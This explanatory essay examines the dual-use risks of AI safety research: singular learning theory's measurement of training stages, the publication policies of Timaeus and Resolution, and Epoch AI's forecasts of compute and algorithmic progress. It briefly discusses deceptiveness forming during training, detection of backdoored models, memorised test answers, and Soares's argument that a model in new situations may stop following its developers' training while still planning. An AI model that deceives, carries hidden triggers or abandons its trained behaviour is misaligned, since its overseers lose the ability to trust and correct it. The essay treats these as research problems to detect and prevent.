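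Since $n$ grows much faster than $\ln n$, accuracy eventually matters more than simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a learning coefficient lower by 5. The complex solution takes over when

$$0.01\,n = 5 \ln n$$

which happens at about 4,170 samples.

| Samples | Penalty for the simple solution's extra loss | Penalty for the complex solution's extra complexity | Odds |
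|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

In SLT, this kind of switch is a phase transition. At 4,170 samples, the learner shifts from giving one solution most of the probability to giving another almost all of it, even though the data doesn't change dramatically at that point.

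The number is only a rough estimate because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If these favoured the simple solution by a constant 5, the switch would come at about 4,730 samples. In a 2024 interview, Murfet told Filan that the constant term mattered in the toy models his group had studied.

A larger gap between the theory and practice is that developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one parameter setting to reduce its error and assigns no probabilities. In a few toy models, gradient descent switches between solutions much as the Bayesian learner would, but nobody has proved that it does so in general, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

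### Estimating the coefficient in a real network

Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by disturbing the trained network and seeing how much worse it gets. They start at the trained parameters and take many small steps. Each step combines a random nudge, a push towards lower loss and a pull back towards the starting point. They then average the loss along the way, $\bar{L}$, and compare it with the loss at the start, $L^*$:

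$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\bar{L} - L^*\right)$$

With a million samples, for example, an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 720. If the network has many other good settings nearby, the steps reach them easily, so the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which are simplified networks for which mathematicians know the true coefficient. The method was accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. This surprised Murfet, a co-author, who had been very pessimistic about estimating the coefficient at that scale. But ordinary networks are more complicated, and he told Filan that researchers had "basically no idea" whether the values for language models were right. He trusted changes in the estimate during training more than the values themselves.

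### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used such changes to divide training into stages. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated the coefficient for copies saved throughout the run. They marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, then used separate tests to find out what the model had learned between the boundaries.

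| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some parts began to look back at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from examples in its input |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

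The first four stages appeared in all five runs that the team compared, each with different random starting parameters. In three runs, the last stage split further. Most of the boundaries between stages were hard to see in the loss, so the coefficient revealed changes that an engineer watching the loss curve would probably miss.

The team also trained a much smaller network to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while the estimated coefficient fell. A safety tester would want to know about a change like this, because average performance does not show it. Common measures of the loss's curvature missed three of the four stage boundaries in that network.

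The method can alert researchers to a change, but Hoogland and colleagues needed other tests to find out what had changed. The number of stages also depends on how much a researcher smooths the curve. And the theory's standard account describes learners moving to more complex solutions, so it doesn't fully explain the stages in which the coefficient fell.

### Larger models

In February 2025, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters, and that a few hundred random samples were often enough for consistent estimates. It planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters that year, and possibly hundreds of billions.

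The largest examples listed in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) are a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from work first released in 2025, and a reward model (which scores answers during RLHF) with 9 billion, from September 2026. GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost 20 times as many parameters as the reward model.

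The method may run on a large model and still give unreliable results. Ji and colleagues tested its reliability on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, using 154 copies saved during its training. They chose a simple skill, picking the right closing bracket, and switched off parts of the network as their main way of finding the 26 components that carried it out. They then checked whether they could identify the same components at the same times from the geometry of the loss.

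The results were mixed. In the finished model, components with higher estimated learning coefficients tended to matter more for the bracket task, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, a version of the estimate hardly followed changes in importance for the 26 components that performed the task (0.09), though it did so fairly well for the other 118 (0.47). Ji and colleagues explain that the 26 grew stronger along directions that already mattered, and the learning coefficient counts such directions without measuring their strength.

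They also found that, under standard settings, the random steps in the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer measuring the solution it started from. Pulling the weights back toward that solution strongly enough to prevent this left the data with almost no influence on the result. When the team kept the changes small in another way, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. So in this model, the part of the measurement specific to SLT added very little to what engineers could already calculate.

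This check covered only one model and one artificial task, but earlier work on large models lacked one like it because researchers hadn't independently worked out which components did what.

### Matching uses

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the 2023 research plan that brought SLT into AI safety, proposed detecting changes during training so that testers would know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could prevent deceptiveness from forming, or stop the run when they saw it begin. Later work added tracing a behaviour back to its training data and choosing data to shape what a model learns. Each of these uses has an obvious counterpart in work aimed only at making models stronger.

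| Ability | Use for safety | Use for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when a skill or value forms | Test for danger at once, or stop the run | End training sooner, or fix a run that has stalled |
| Trace behaviour to training data | Find and remove the data behind a harmful tendency | Find the data that teach a useful skill, and get more of it |
| Choose data to shape the model | Favour a solution that stays honest in new situations | Teach the same skill with less data |
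| Measure a solution's complexity | Tell real ability from memorised test answers | Choose training settings and architectures that generalise better |
| Find how far a model can be compressed | Estimate how easily a thief could copy it | Run the model on cheaper hardware |

Some safety uses have gone further than others. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) develops a way to trace a model's behaviour to its training data at each stage of training, on the theory that training moves through a series of distinct solutions. Timaeus began work on memorised test answers and on compression with the British government's AI Security Institute. Noticing a value as it forms is still only a hope. The stages in Hoogland's language model all concerned predicting text, and that model, with 3 million parameters, is far too weak to have anything like a dishonest goal.

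Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment gives the best evidence that people can shape a model by choosing its training data. The experiment involved two algorithms, one that checked that the brackets were properly nested and one that just counted them. Both did equally well in training, so only the learning coefficient could separate them in Watanabe's formula. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected each algorithm's coefficient, and added examples that should make one algorithm more complex.

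They trained 100 networks on each dataset. Networks trained on the original data averaged 31% on test cases that only the nesting algorithm gets right. The average fell to 0.4% with examples designed to make nesting more complex, and all 100 networks learned to count. It rose to 50% with examples designed to make counting more complex, but for a reason they hadn't predicted. Those examples made both algorithms simpler, and simplified nesting more.

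To do this, they needed trained networks that used each algorithm and a test to distinguish them. An engineer who wants a model to be better at mathematics has both, since a mathematics exam can serve as the test. A safety team that wants an honest model may have neither, because a model that only looks honest has been trained to pass the available tests. At present, the technique may therefore be easier to use for improving capabilities than for the purpose its inventors intended.

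Wang and Murfet's experiment in speeding up induction heads comes close to such a use. When they gave the relevant words four times the normal weight, the models often formed three of these heads instead of one or two. But this was one structure in a tiny model, and it doesn't show that a company could train a commercial model for less. Chen and colleagues got a similar result without SLT, and engineers already have other ways to select data by its effect on test scores. The experiment probably speeds up AI very little beyond what would have happened anyway.

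*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same approach to a reward model, changing the weight of each pair of answers in the training data to reduce the model's biases. Companies use reward models to make chatbots better behaved and more useful, so the benefits of improving them would be hard to confine to safety.

Timaeus's review of its research in 2024 lists no case in which SLT made a model more capable or cheaper to train. A company that used SLT this way might well keep it private, as Anthropic generally does with better training methods, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody has.

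The largest risk may be that SLT helps engineers design new architectures. SLT predicts that, for a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the avoidable part of its error on new examples is about $\lambda/n$. If a new design halved the learning coefficient $\lambda$ without losing accuracy, it would need half the data for the same result. Lau and colleagues found that larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step into the next) all lowered an image classifier's estimated coefficient and raised its accuracy on new images. Engineers already knew these techniques, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to find a better architecture.

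Murfet thought SLT could advance capabilities mainly through architecture, especially if progress stalled and needed a new theoretical insight. He also thought progress so far had required "essentially no theory". If companies can keep improving AI by scaling and experiment, a theory of learning will speed them up less.

### Whether large models learn in phases

Several of these uses assume that important changes happen at identifiable moments. Murfet told Filan it was still unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models. Such a model learns many things at once. While one part is between stages, another may be steadily memorising the names of American presidents, so the overall curve never levels off.

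His answer was to look for transitions in separate parts of the network. A researcher can freeze every weight except those in one attention head and estimate the coefficient for that head alone. He also had early results showing similar stages in GPT-2 Small, a model about 50 times the size of Hoogland's. Hoogland and colleagues expected the changes to be more gradual in larger models. Pythia-1B learned the bracket skill gradually and only in part, which fits that expectation.

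*Towards Developmental Interpretability* listed ways its own plan could fail. Most structures might form gradually, with only a few large ones appearing in transitions. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort through them, or so large that researchers would have to reinterpret most of the network each time. Or the structures might form separately, with no way to combine them into an account of the whole model.

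Gradual learning would weaken the case for SLT as a warning system, because testers would have no clear moment to stop a run and look for deception. Engineers would also have no clear moment to end training and save money. The methods for choosing data would be less affected, because they depend on how a solution responds when the data change, and a developer can use that response even if the skill grows slowly.

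A reviewer of the 2023 plan similarly argued that the theory could help explain how networks generalise, "phase transitions or no", and that this deserved more attention than the transitions. The reviewer also wanted an explanation of why some architectures, such as transformers, work so well. A good explanation would help safety researchers predict what a network will do in new situations, and would also help engineers know what to look for in a replacement for the transformer.

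## How Timaeus and Resolution decide what to study and publish

The people who brought SLT into AI safety expected from the start that it might also help engineers. In 2023, when they asked donors to fund a six-month test of the approach, they warned that it could accidentally speed up AI, but declined to describe how. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less sure about the longer term. Their plan included a confidential assessment of the risk and a fellowship for someone to work on it.

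They started Timaeus with the money, which was $143,000 according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). In its launch announcement that October, Timaeus promised that by the end of its current round of research it would have "institutional forms" to help it manage the risk. It also named a second risk, that drawing more scientists into AI safety might speed up AI. It answered that scientists would take an interest anyway as the dangers became more visible, so the open questions were when they would start and what they would work on.

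A reader asked whether Timaeus had considered keeping its research private by default, since interpretability might lead to dangerous systems long before anyone knew how to direct a superintelligence. Timaeus replied that it already did so. It thought its current projects carried no significant risk of advancing AI capabilities as a side effect, and it would keep deciding project by project.

### What came of the promise

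Four months later, Timaeus (2024) published a progress report listing four papers, a free software package for estimating the learning coefficient, a week-long conference in Oxford, and talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report didn't mention the institutional forms or the confidential assessment. The assessment may well have taken place, but outsiders had no way to tell.

Timaeus changed its publication rule later that year. In a new funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the group said it would aim by default to publish in the major conferences and journals. It would consider capability risk case by case, with a risk assessment for each project. Resolution, the larger organisation that Timaeus joined in 2026, has an even more open rule.

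| Date | Default | Check |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None | A decision for each project |
| 2024 | Publish in major conferences and journals | A risk assessment for each project |
| June 2026 (Resolution) | Publish openly and fast | "Dual-use review" |

In 2023 the group's rule set no default on whether to hold back a project, but from 2024 holding one back required a reason. The group's practice probably changed less than its rule, because it had already released its main tool, with instructions for newcomers, under the earlier, stricter rule.

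Meanwhile, the founders' original reassurance had less and less support. They had called the risk quite low for a year in which their methods worked only on small models, but by February 2025 the methods ran on models with billions of parameters. Timaeus had also grown from four people to eight, had about $2.5 million for the year, and counted outreach to the companies building leading models as part of its mission (Timaeus, 2025). Those companies are best placed to use SLT, whether for safety or for other purposes.

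Timaeus left at least one project unpublished for a reason unrelated to capability risk. The project tried to tell whether a model had learned to answer a test's questions or had memorised the answers. In August 2026, Timaeus explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable. Someone outside the group had also proposed and finished a project similar to Timaeus's plan for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. These cases suggest that others may soon find what Timaeus holds back, at least when the idea applies the theory rather than adding new mathematics.

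### Murfet's reasoning

Daniel Murfet, who later became Timaeus's head of research, told Filan in 2024 that he had discussed the risk of speeding up AI with the Timaeus team and some junior researchers at MIRI, among others, but still had no systematic way of dealing with it. The group relied on case-by-case judgement, giving priority to research directions whose likely benefit to alignment seemed to justify their likely contribution to capabilities. He thought its work at the time passed that test.

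Murfet's argument depends on what it will take to get from today's AI to AGI. If scaling and sensible engineering are enough, companies will get there with or without SLT, and his research adds little danger. But progress might stall because current models can't represent some kind of reasoning that people do. Companies would then need a real insight into architecture, training or data to get any further, and a better theory of how data shape a network could supply it. He called the balance in this case "more mixed", and said the group would have to reconsider if progress did plateau and theory seemed likely to restart it.

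He leaned towards going ahead. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then find out that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years. He thought people should try unless someone had a very strong argument that trying was dangerous. But the same reasoning also supports holding back, because it would be at least as embarrassing to learn that a safety group had supplied the last missing piece of AGI.

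The plan to reconsider at a plateau also has a practical weakness, because nobody can take back what is already in print. A company that got stuck in 2028 could read everything Timaeus had published since 2023. So the time to worry about a plateau is before it arrives, when the chance of one may look small. Suppose there is a 5% chance that capabilities stall and that published work on SLT then ends the stall a year early. The expected speed-up is

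$$0.05 \times 365 \approx 18 \text{ days}$$

Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few days. The 5% is invented, but even a low probability of ending a stall matters, because that would speed up AI by far more than a typical training trick does.

### Whether alignment needs theory

Murfet was more willing to take this risk because he suspected that alignment, unlike capabilities, can't get far without theory. He thought deep learning had worked because it was, in some sense, easy. In his view, large networks tend to work if engineers do fairly sensible things, and the theory involved is shallow compared with what he had seen in mathematics and physics. He worried that this success had made people overconfident about alignment, which is a different problem.

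His reason for thinking the problems differ comes from an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI, which Murfet restated in his own terms:

1. Patterns in the training data largely determine the structures that form inside a network.
2. Some patterns are deeper than others, in that they explain more of what the network sees. Arithmetic is Soares's example, since it applies to countless different scenes.
3. Methods such as RLHF work by adding data about how the model should behave. The patterns in those data may be shallower than the ones behind reasoning and planning.
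4. When a model meets situations unlike its training, it may keep the deep structures and lose the shallow ones.

If that happened, the model could still plan but would no longer follow what its developers had taught it. Tests in familiar situations wouldn't give any warning. Murfet wanted measurements that could identify which structures in a network would survive such a change, and he thought SLT might eventually provide them. He acknowledged that this was an optimistic story without much support so far.

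Filan wasn't sure that overconfidence was the right diagnosis. It seemed to him that the view that machines just want to learn was common among the computer scientists Murfet was criticising. He thought many people were optimistic about current methods for a different reason. They believed the key to alignment might be in the data, and developers only had to find a way to use it. If they are right, step 3 is the weak one, because human writing is full of patterns about what people value, and those patterns might be as deep as the patterns of arithmetic.

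Filan then pointed out that whether a lack of theory is holding back capabilities and whether it is holding back alignment are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

| | Capabilities don't need new theory | Capabilities need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Theory is very valuable and adds little danger | Compare how fast theory would help each |
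| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | Compare how fast theory would help each | Theory is mostly harmful |

Filan joked that for the bottom right you would want to "erase knowledge of linear algebra from the world". Murfet liked the scheme and placed himself at the top left. He said he would have to think less of theoretical work if the big companies' experiments were solving the core problems of alignment while capabilities were getting stuck.

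The two combinations Filan left open are quite different in practice. If neither field needs theory, a paper on SLT does little good or harm, and its main drawback is that it takes up talented people's time. If both fields need theory, the same paper might unblock progress in both, and a lot depends on who reads it first. A check before publication is most useful in this second case, because sharing a result only with alignment researchers could give them a head start.

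### Evidence since 2024

Capabilities have mostly developed as Murfet expected. They came closest to a plateau in late 2024, when the largest new models disappointed, but companies got past this by training models to reason at length. In *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks this change has probably sped up general progress in AI. The change required a lot of compute and engineering but no deep theory of learning. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of AI-run research also suggest that progress can come without such theory, since the winning solutions mostly combined methods already in the literature.

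Companies getting past one stall without theory doesn't guarantee that they can do it again. But they now have another way out, because AI can do some of the theory itself. Resolution cites the settling of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign of the leading models' progress in mathematics. A company that ran out of engineering tricks could set thousands of copies of such a model to work on learning theory. It would then depend less on a small nonprofit's discoveries, though its models would presumably start by reading the nonprofit's published work.

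Test scores show that capabilities haven't needed theory, but the evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. In spring 2026, Lynette Bye reported in Transformer's *Capabilities + Risks* section that progress on alignment had "calmed nerves", but that some of the biggest problems were far from solved. The progress came mainly from the kind of experimental work that Murfet had doubted in 2024, so it counts somewhat against his view. It doesn't refute him, because his argument implies that such methods will look good until the situation changes. This also makes the question hard to settle in time, since a failure of alignment in new conditions may show up only once those conditions are dangerous.

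It is also possible that alignment needs a theory and SLT isn't the right one. Ji and colleagues found that in a model with a billion parameters, the part of the measurement specific to SLT added very little to ordinary curvature. If this holds more widely, publishing work on SLT is safe because it isn't much use to anyone.

Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus with two others, made the case for theory in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) by comparing AI to steam engines. Hoogland argued that people needed a scientific understanding of the engines to prevent disasters. Engines ran for a century before that science existed, which fits Murfet's view of capabilities. But thermodynamics later helped engineers build much more efficient engines, and a theory of learning could do the same for AI.

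### The move to Resolution

In June 2026, staff of Timaeus and members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute announced a new nonprofit, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, who had led the institute's science.

Before anyone trains an AI, Resolution wants reasons to be confident that it will behave well. It plans to pursue many theoretical ideas at once, any of which could fail, and to use AI to speed up the work. These ideas include SLT and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too difficult to check directly. The founders expect the ideas to complement each other. For example, SLT might reveal when in training developers can best influence a model, while debate might help them decide what they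 want it to learn.

They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they would be free to speak out loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. As they put it, "We might need to yell". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461*, saying it would let them raise the alarm if they thought Anthropic or the other leading companies were doing something dangerous.

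Resolution says it will normally release its work openly and quickly so that other organisations can build on it, but releases are "subject to dual-use review". In its launch announcement, it didn't explain who carries out the review, what would count against a paper, or whether a research director could overrule the result. Each director will have a good deal of freedom over what to study and whom to hire, and will report to Irving.

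Few people have seen as closely as Irving how a method designed for safety can end up in a commercial product. After working on RLHF at OpenAI, he took the argument for scaling to DeepMind, where he led teams that built its first large language models. The announcement presents this record as a qualification, though critics of RLHF and of scaling would consider it a reason for concern.

Resolution hopes for a similar path. It wants a better understanding of deep learning to change how companies carry out the later stages of training, so it has to share its results. A method that made models more reliably honest would probably also make them easier to sell. A useful review has to estimate how much sooner the work would give companies something they were going to get anyway, because a strict review would block such work and a lax one would let nearly everything through. ARC Evals showed in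 2023 that an organisation can at least describe the kinds of material it withholds, and why, without revealing the material.

Resolution also plans to invest in security, mainly so that AI companies will trust it with unreleased models. The same precautions would help it keep private any result that fails the review.

### The grant and its limits

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first. Its grant is $108 million, plus up to $52 million more if hiring goes well and the work needs the computing power. Resolution says confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Manifund calls it Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The full $160 million is more than 1,100 times what Timaeus started with.

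The money will pay for researchers, use of existing AI models, and chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution says it will do "no large training runs", though it gives no figure for "large". This promise rules out building a leading model, but it does much less to prevent Resolution's published methods from speeding up AI, because such methods often come from small experiments. The largest model in the 2020 scaling-laws paper had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper still guided the design of GPT-3.

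If Resolution spent the entire grant on computing power in a single year, that would be about 3% of what OpenAI is thought to have spent on computing power for research and development in 2024. Resolution could therefore hardly speed up AI through computing power alone. It would need an idea or a tool that the companies lacked.

### Automating alignment research

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worried in a 2026 post that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research could lead to a lot of capabilities progress, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher.

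Ngo has a grievance against Resolution, which offered him a job and then withdrew the offer because it worried that his public statements about politics would put off other recruits. He didn't invent his concern about automation afterwards, though, since he had already written it down and shared it with Resolution during the interviews. He admits that he never pressed the founders on how they would deal with it. He also argued that an organisation that gives way to vague worries about a recruit can't be trusted to handle dual-use research with integrity. But one hiring decision is weak evidence of how Resolution would treat a risky paper.

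His point about automation is more serious. Capabilities researchers can often check an AI's work with a test score or, eventually, revenue. Alignment researchers have to rely much more on human judgement, which may be wrong. So a system good enough to do alignment research would probably do capabilities research at least as well, but one good enough to do capabilities research may not do alignment research as well.

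Much of what Resolution plans is too ordinary to speed up AI. It expects to begin with instructions for existing coding agents, tools that let one company's model check another's work, and good engineering habits. AI companies have far more people working on all of this. Resolution also intends its system to use theory and experiments as separate checks for false progress. Companies have less need for these checks when they already have a score to aim at.

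The plan to teach AI better research judgement is harder to defend on those grounds. Resolution wants to bring together experts who are good at judging which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running, give them many chances to use that judgement, and gather data so that models can learn it. *IdeaTaste* found that current AI agents are still weak at parts of this. If a lack of such judgement is what still holds back automated research at the AI companies, data that teach it could be worth more to them than any theorem about learning.

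A review of papers might not cover those data, because Resolution could share them, or the tools trained on them, without writing a paper. Resolution hopes to share its automation with other alignment groups where it can, but says it is unclear how that will fit with the security it needs for access to unreleased models.

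## Epoch AI's trend research and the case for forecasting

Resolution's dual-use reviewers will need to know how fast AI is progressing, because the same training trick advances a faster field by fewer days. Most published figures on that speed come from Epoch AI, which began in April 2022. The institute wrote in its *2022 impact report* that it wanted to "enable better governance" by forecasting AI.

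According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $1.96 million that June. It has since raised its total to about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, gave $600,000 in 2025. Epoch AI also earns money from clients, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the EU's AI Office.

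### What it measures

Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, and estimates trends from them. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated that November:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | Up 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | Up 3.5-fold a year |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Up 2.5-fold a year |
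| Chip performance per dollar | Up 49% a year since 2023 |
| Largest known AI data centre | Equal to 1.5 million H100 chips |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Up 14 points a year since September 2024 |

The capability index deals with a practical problem. Leading models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so a chart of that test goes flat while AI keeps improving. The index combines 41 tests. It gives each model a capability $C$, and each test a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$. The model's expected score on the test is

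$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a difficulty of 145.4 and a steepness of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 25% on it, and a model at 150 should score 72%. By the same formula, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which stood at 166 in September 2026, should score 99%. ARC-AGI can no longer separate the leading models, so the index has to rely on harder tests.

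A single number also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test that used images, than their overall capability predicted. Google DeepMind funded the research, and members of its safety team helped write the paper.

### Separating better methods from more compute

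AI models improve because developers use more compute and because they get more out of it. Both have risen together for years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues dealt with this by adding a model's publication date to the 2022 scaling formula and fitting the result to about 230 language models. The 2025 paper uses the capability scores instead. It assumes that

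$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the compute used in training, $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods and data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every model a capability score. (The paper uses an earlier scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.)
2. Find $k$ by comparing models that a developer built in the same way but with different amounts of compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.
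3. Subtract $k \ln F$ from the score of each leading model. What remains is $b$, which rose by 0.297 units a year.
4. Work out how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. The answer is $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$.

So better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Step 2 is the weak point, because the result depends on which model family is used to estimate $k$, and each family contained only four models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold annual reduction, while using Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold reduction.

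Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the latest estimate, a personal one by Anson Ho, lead author on both papers. The estimate covers all training, including the reinforcement learning that the earlier studies largely missed.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
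| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The first is a 95% confidence interval, the second covers all three Llama families, and the third is what Ho considers 80% likely. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the best guess might change from day to day. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A critic argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

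This uncertainty has a limited effect on estimates of how much a single training trick speeds up AI. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold, and a 10% gain equals about nine days of progress. As the yearly improvement in methods goes from twofold to 50-fold, which is Ho's range, the same gain goes from 15 days down to six.

The source of the improvement matters more. Ho thinks much of it comes from better training data, on which companies spend billions, rather than better algorithms. Some may also come from a few old ideas that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured to the switch from an older design to transformers, and most of the rest to the 2022 correction of the scaling advice. They ran tiny experiments and extrapolated the results to models at least 100,000 times larger. But if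 they are roughly right, most papers on training methods hardly affect the pace of AI, and one of the two advances that did affect it was a scaling law.

### How long governments have

Governments can use forecasts to estimate how much time they have to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes how, as training gets cheaper, the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first and almost anyone can reach it later. If the ability is dangerous, such as help with designing a biological weapon, governments have the time in between to build defences.

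Suppose a company trains the first model with such an ability, and a government wants to know when a group with a thousandth of the compute could do the same. If the compute needed halves every year, the government has ten years. If it falls tenfold a year, the government has three years, and at 50-fold a year, about 21 months. These timelines call for very different plans, so narrowing the range would be valuable. If the gains depend on scale, a small group would have to wait longer than the average rate implies. Gundlach and colleagues found only about an eightfold total gain over the older design at the smallest scale they considered.

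Governments might also want to know if AI suddenly sped up, for example because it had begun to do most AI research itself. Ho and colleagues tested whether the capability scores would reveal this. In simulated data, they could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has really sped up, and the method never misses a real case. After an alarm, the chance is still only

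$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.38} \approx 23\%$$

An alarm would justify an investigation, but hardly emergency measures by a government. On real data, the method showed that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024, just short of the doubling the team had set as its test. Epoch AI could therefore detect a change of that size in public data, but only in hindsight.

### A compute threshold in European law

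Some laws already depend on the link between compute and capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers of such models must evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by inspecting models, restricting their market access and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

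A compute threshold is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. The threshold also exempts small developers, since few of them can afford that much compute. The European Commission has cited Epoch AI's estimate that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

As with the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, better methods weaken the link between training compute and capability. On the estimates above, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability from $10^{25}$ operations to between $5 \times 10^{23}$ (at 2.7-fold a year) and $10^{22}$ (at tenfold). A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of models that are as capable as those it first covered. Larger budgets also push ordinary models over it. *AI model providers' outdated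 regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

Newer training methods also weaken the link between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it started from a smaller model and put more of its effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5 was still clearly more capable. Both models were probably above the EU's threshold, so the law would have covered them, but ranking them by compute would have put the less capable model first.

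A regulator can count reinforcement learning as training, but it is harder to include the computation a model does while answering a question. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the main compute thresholds ignore this computation, and recommends keeping the thresholds only as a first filter. Caputo thinks the EU would have to interpret the words "used for its training" quite broadly to cover it.

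The law can adapt, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and Article 51 requires it to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. To use these powers, the Commission needs someone to measure capability and the pace of algorithmic progress. The case for this kind of research gets stronger as compute alone becomes a worse guide to capability, even though the results are very uncertain.

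### Who uses the figures

The same figures can also help people who want to build AI faster. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, says in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that up-to-date data on AI are crucial for decisions "in investments, governance and elsewhere". He acknowledges that many of Epoch AI's projects may advance AI, including its work on scaling laws and on the obstacles to further scaling. The organisation takes no side on whether faster progress would be good, and its staff disagree. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which creates data for automating work.

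*AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, shows how hard it is to separate the audiences for a forecast. Epoch AI examined whether shortages of power, chips or data would stop companies from scaling up before 2030, and judged each obstacle "likely to be surmountable", according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*. A government can take this as a reason to prepare for much stronger AI, and an investor who had worried about a data centre standing idle can take it as a reason to pay for one.

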